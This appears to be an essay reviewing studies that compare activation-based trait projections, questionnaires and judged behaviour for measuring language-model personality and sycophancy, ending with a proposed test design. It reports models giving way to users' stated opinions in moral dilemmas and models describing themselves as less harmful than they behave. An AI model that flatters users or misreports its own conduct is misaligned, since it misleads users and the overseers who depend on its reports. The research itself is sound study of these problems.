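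Ma and colleagues come fairly close to making this comparison for the Big Five. They scored three small chat models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) in four ways, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the scores come from questionnaires, IPIP-NEO-120 and IPIP-BFFM-50. The judged score is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the model's answers to open questions. The fourth score comes from the model's activations, by a method they call persona-vector neutrality interpolation.

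### Placing a model between two extremes

The method starts by having the model answer the same questions under a trait-promoting, a trait-suppressing and a neutral prompt. The judge rates the promoting and suppressing answers, which gives two end points, s₊ and s₋. It never rates the neutral answers. Instead, the researchers average the activations over each set of answers (h₊, h₋ and h₀) and calculate how far along the trait direction the neutral answers lie:

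v = h₊ − h₋

w = ((h₀ − h₋) · v) / (v · v)

score = s₋ + w(s₊ − s₋)

If the neutral answers project to the same point as the suppressing ones, w is 0 and the score is s₋. If they project to the same point as the promoting ones, w is 1 and the score is s₊. Values of w below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

For extraversion in Qwen, both questionnaires came closer than the projection to the judge's direct rating of the model's open-ended answers. The judge's rating was 58.8, and the questionnaires gave 47.5 and 66.7. The projection's final score was 42.9, which made the model look a good deal less outgoing than the judge did. The judge gave the suppressing answers an average of 15.0 and the promoting answers 75.5, so w must have been (42.9 − 15.0) / 60.5, or about 0.46. The direct rating was 72% of the way between the same end points.

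Extraversion is an unfavorable example for the method, though. Ma and colleagues don't calculate the mean absolute gap from the judged scores, but their published averages are enough to work it out. The table uses the scores from the test in which they varied the questions. Each cell shows this gap, followed by the correlation with the judged scores, both over the five traits.

| Model | Activation-based | IPIP-NEO-120 | IPIP-BFFM-50 |
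|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5 (0.95) | 9.0 (0.93) | 15.3 (0.77) |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 (0.99) | 18.7 (0.87) | 25.1 (0.89) |
| Mistral-7B | 12.6 (0.97) | 11.7 (0.90) | 13.7 (0.89) |

Over the ten scores for Qwen and Llama, the average gap from judged behavior is about 7 points for the activation-based score, 14 for the longer questionnaire and 20 for the shorter one. The activation-based score is the closest of the three in seven of the ten cases. In Mistral, it is no longer closer on average, although it still has the highest correlation with judged behavior.

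### Why the smaller gap is weak evidence

The activation-based score has an advantage because the judge that scores behavior also sets its end points. The judge gave Qwen's answers 80.5 for agreeableness when the prompt asked for the opposite, and 98.5 when it asked for agreeableness. The activation-based score has to fall within those 18 points whatever the activations are, and the judged score of 93.3 does too. Questionnaire scores aren't tied to the judge's scale in this way. A rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 75 on the common scale, but there is no reason a 75 from the judge should mean the same thing.

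Replacing the projection with the midpoint of the two end points for every trait in Qwen raises the average gap only from 5.5 points to 6.6, so most of the method's closeness to the judge comes from the judge. The projection can make a large difference only where the end points are far apart, which in Qwen is the case for extraversion and neuroticism. On those two traits, the method's average gap was 11.8 points, worse than the longer questionnaire's 8.8 and slightly better than the shorter one's 13.8. The activation-based score for neuroticism was also too high in all three models, by 8 to 20 points.

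The correlations avoid the problem of comparing score levels, but each covers only five traits, and the methods agree that these models are high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Any measure that reflects an assistant's usual manner will therefore show a high correlation. A second test that varied the role description instead of the questions produced almost the same averages, so it adds little.

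It is also unclear whether the judge was rating behavior. The extraversion questions include how the model recharges after a long day and what it does when it arrives at a party where it knows few people. A chat model does neither, so its answers are closer to written responses to a questionnaire than to behavior toward a user. The activation-based method uses the same kind of question, which is another similarity between it and the judged score.

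Ma and colleagues claim that their method lowers variance across prompts, but they don't claim that its scores are accurate, and they state that the absolute values can reflect the judge's preferences. The evidence for stability is good. Across ten sets of questions, the standard deviation of Qwen's extraversion score was 15.3 when judged directly and 2.5 with their method. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved the lower end point from 15.0 to 20.5 but the final score only from 42.9 to 42.5. However, the ten sets contained different questions about extraversion, not paraphrases of the same ones. A model might really be more outgoing when answering some sets than others, and a score that hardly changes would miss that difference.

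### A probe that recognized the dilemma

Eker's *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, an undated blog post about a course project, reports a sycophancy experiment with a firmer behavioral measure. The experiment repeats part of *The Personality Illusion* with two reasoning models, versions of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each model filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire under 27 combinations of settings, reasoning at length before every rating. It then answered 52 moral dilemmas, and answered again after a user stated the opposite opinion.

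The Qwen model gave way 31.2% of the time and the Llama model 11.9%. No Big Five trait predicted giving way in either model, and the correlations for agreeableness were −0.023 and −0.020. If each correlation is based on the 27 settings, as the design suggests, chance alone would shift it by about 0.2 in either direction, so these results rule out a strong relation but not a weak one.

Eker then trained a linear probe to predict from activations whether the model would give way. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.788, but a prediction based only on which dilemma the model had been shown reached 0.783, so the result is little evidence in favor of internal measurements.

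Suppose, for example, that a model gives way in 8 of 10 runs on one dilemma and 2 of 10 on another. A predictor that can only tell the dilemmas apart will give every run of the first a high score and every run of the second a low score. There are 100 ways to pair a run in which the model gave way with one in which it held firm. The predictor orders 64 of these pairs correctly and 4 wrongly, and ties on 32, so its AUROC is 0.80 across the two dilemmas, although it is 0.50, or chance, within each.

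Eker removed this information by subtracting each dilemma's average from its activations, and the linear probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. The original comparison was also unfair to the questionnaire, because the probe could use the dilemma as a clue, while a self-report describes the model in general and can't change with the dilemma.

Some internal signal remained, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.672 on dilemmas it had not seen in training. Reading the activations at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.571 to 0.702. Duszenko and colleagues, who tested the same two models with factual questions, also found that sycophancy became easier to detect as the reasoning went on. Eker concludes that much of the outcome depends on the randomness of text generation, citing nearly identical activations (a cosine above 0.999) before runs in which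 the model gave in and runs in which it did not. This evidence is not decisive, since almost identical prompts will produce almost identical activations, and a small difference could still matter.

Asking a model the same question several times may be more practical than using trait projections or self-reports. The models gave way most on dilemmas they had answered inconsistently before any user objected. On the dilemmas where they rarely gave way, their first answer was the same 99.5% of the time. Repeated questioning doesn't require access to activations or trust in self-reports, but it only identifies which questions are risky, not which models are.

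### When the criterion is a decision

In Eker's experiment, comparing the model's two answers shows whether it gave way. A judge's rating can differ from behavior. When Sun and Zhang steered a model in economic games, its talk of forgiveness went with less forgiving choices. Steering strongly away from altruism also increased the model's offers in two games, but the judge's ratings did not clearly reflect this. The model's vocabulary did change as expected. In the Dictator Game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response when steered away from altruism and 0.02 times when steered toward it. If a projection and a judge both respond to vocabulary, a study that uses the judge as its criterion will overrate the projection. Sun and Zhang used no questionnaire, so their experiment can't show whether self-reports would have matched behavior any better.

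Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied one trait, risk-taking, by steering four open chat models with the same directions during questionnaires and during tasks, in separate conversations. The tasks were the card game from their earlier work and a game in which the model decides how far to inflate a balloon that may burst. One questionnaire had direct questions about risky activities, and the other was a Big Five inventory that they scored for a typical risk-taker's profile.

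They built directions from four sources. They measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects that random directions produced, and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk questionnaire) |
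| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions built from descriptions of people changed what the models reported about themselves, but had no effect on their choices above the threshold in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. These directions included one made with the usual persona-vector method, from answers the model wrote when prompted to be risk-seeking and bold. Raising the steering strength as much as eightfold didn't change the result.

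The directions from the models' own choices had very large effects on behavior, but kept only 7% of their effect when used on the other task. The apparent effect of task instructions on both behavior and self-reports came mostly from their mention of quantities, such as flipping as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed that and other superficial cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on behavior remained, which was too little to count.

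Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-reports. When they reversed the self-report direction, the model reported more caution while taking more risk, or less caution while taking less risk, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a developer relying on the questionnaire would have misjudged how the model's behavior had changed.

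Kocielnik and colleagues' result on persona vectors suggests that a direction built from trait descriptions may be closer to a model's self-description than to its decisions. But Sun and Zhang made their model much more generous by steering it with a direction built in much the same way. The results may differ because the studies tested different traits, or because Sun and Zhang's model wrote a justification along with its decision, while Kocielnik and colleagues read the decision from the probabilities of the possible answers. Neither result shows how well an unsteered projection predicts a choice.

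### What a fair test would look like

Psychologists' standard design for comparing methods is Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits in the same individuals with several methods, then correlate every score with every other. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the design, lists the rules for interpreting the matrix. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well, and better than scores for different traits, whether those come from different methods or the same one.

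Here is an invented example with two traits. The numbers are correlations with behavior across a set of fine-tunes.

| | Sycophantic behavior | Extraverted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy projection | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion projection | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy questionnaire | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The extraversion questionnaire predicts sycophancy better than the sycophancy questionnaire does, so both are probably measuring something more general, such as a habit of agreeing with statements. If the two questionnaires also correlate at 0.80 with each other, their scores depend more on the method than on the trait. Researchers who tested only sycophancy would miss this, because they would find correlations of 0.50 for the projection and 0.40 for the questionnaire and conclude that both work.

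Language models can pass such a check under favorable conditions. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied it to models playing 75 assigned personas, using three methods to measure six narrow traits. Two methods agreed on a trait better than chance in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests passed all three rules. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always passed, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, both aspects of openness, often failed. Assigned personas differ from one another far more than ordinary chat models do, and the study did not measure activations.

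Researchers who compared activations with self-reports have found poor agreement. Martorell and Bianchi found that a model's ratings of one state usually tracked another state's projection better than the projection for the state being rated. Ma and colleagues tested whether their directions distinguish similar traits. Extraversion directions from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another and 0.58 with a direction for assertiveness. This is encouraging, but the test didn't compare activations with self-reports or behavior.

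#### The criterion

The test needs a record of behavior that favors neither projections nor self-reports. A model judge is a poor sole criterion because its ratings may share a bias with self-reports, and training against a judge has already made judge scores and projections move in opposite directions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used human ratings as its main criterion for this reason. It also included a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but the matrix compared its questionnaire with another questionnaire. For some traits, a model's choices in tasks are a good alternative, such as whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure.

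Researchers can also create the fact that the model has to report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this by intervening in the computations of eight open models and asking them whether anything had been done to them. Their reports were no better than guesses, although their activations contained the information. A model fine-tuned to detect such interventions succeeded almost perfectly, so the question was answerable. Activations were clearly more informative than self-reports here, but the study tested the detection of artificial disturbances rather than the measurement of traits or the prediction of behavior.

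#### Prompts and controls

The prompts that supply the projection should differ from those that measure behavior. Otherwise a predictor can succeed by identifying which question was asked, as Eker's probe did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study of when trained-in behavior returns, averages activations at the last prompt token over one set of questions and measures behavior on a separate set. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, change the kind of task as well. They found internal features for all the Big Five traits by contrasting opposite reactions to the same situation, then used those features to steer the model in new situations and in tests of social ability. They used one model and no questionnaire, and their results also come from steering.

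The questionnaire should be given in its own conversation, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend in their earlier work on stated intentions. The projection should come from text the model writes before it sees any questionnaire item.

Self-reports also need a control in which the questions are not about the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behavior just as well as its answers about itself, and so did other models' answers about themselves. The one consistent difference was that models reported less harmful behavior for themselves than for agents in general. So even a questionnaire that predicts behavior might contain no information specific to the model that answered it. An equivalent control for projections would be a classifier given only the text,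 since reading the activations adds nothing if that classifier predicts behavior as well as the projections do.

#### How many models

Activation scales differ between models, so the most practical sample is a large set of fine-tunes of one model, with the trait directions fixed in advance. The set should include fine-tunes on harmless data and several models trained toward the same trait with varying success, so that the correlation doesn't depend only on differences between obvious groups.

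The comparison needs a large sample of models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, which would hide almost any realistic difference between projections and questionnaires. With 100, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. Eker's attempts to reduce sycophancy by steering also show the risk of small samples, since large effects in pilots with 15 to 29 cases disappeared with about 130.

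Measuring projections takes too little computing time to be the obstacle. Ma and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to measure five traits in a model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* gives about ten hours per trait for a full search over layers and steering strengths, but a test that only reads projections can skip most of that search. Human ratings are more expensive, and most of these studies lack them.

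Developers already collect this kind of data on their own models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's account of how it tested the model, has a welfare assessment with self-reports, behavioral tests and emotion probes. According to *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary by an outside reader, the model's answers in 83% of interviews included a warning that training may have made its self-reports unreliable. The assessment covers the model's welfare rather than traits such as sycophancy, but a developer could repeat the same three measurements on the many versions it trains before a release. This would provide the sample that outside researchers have to build from fine-tunes.
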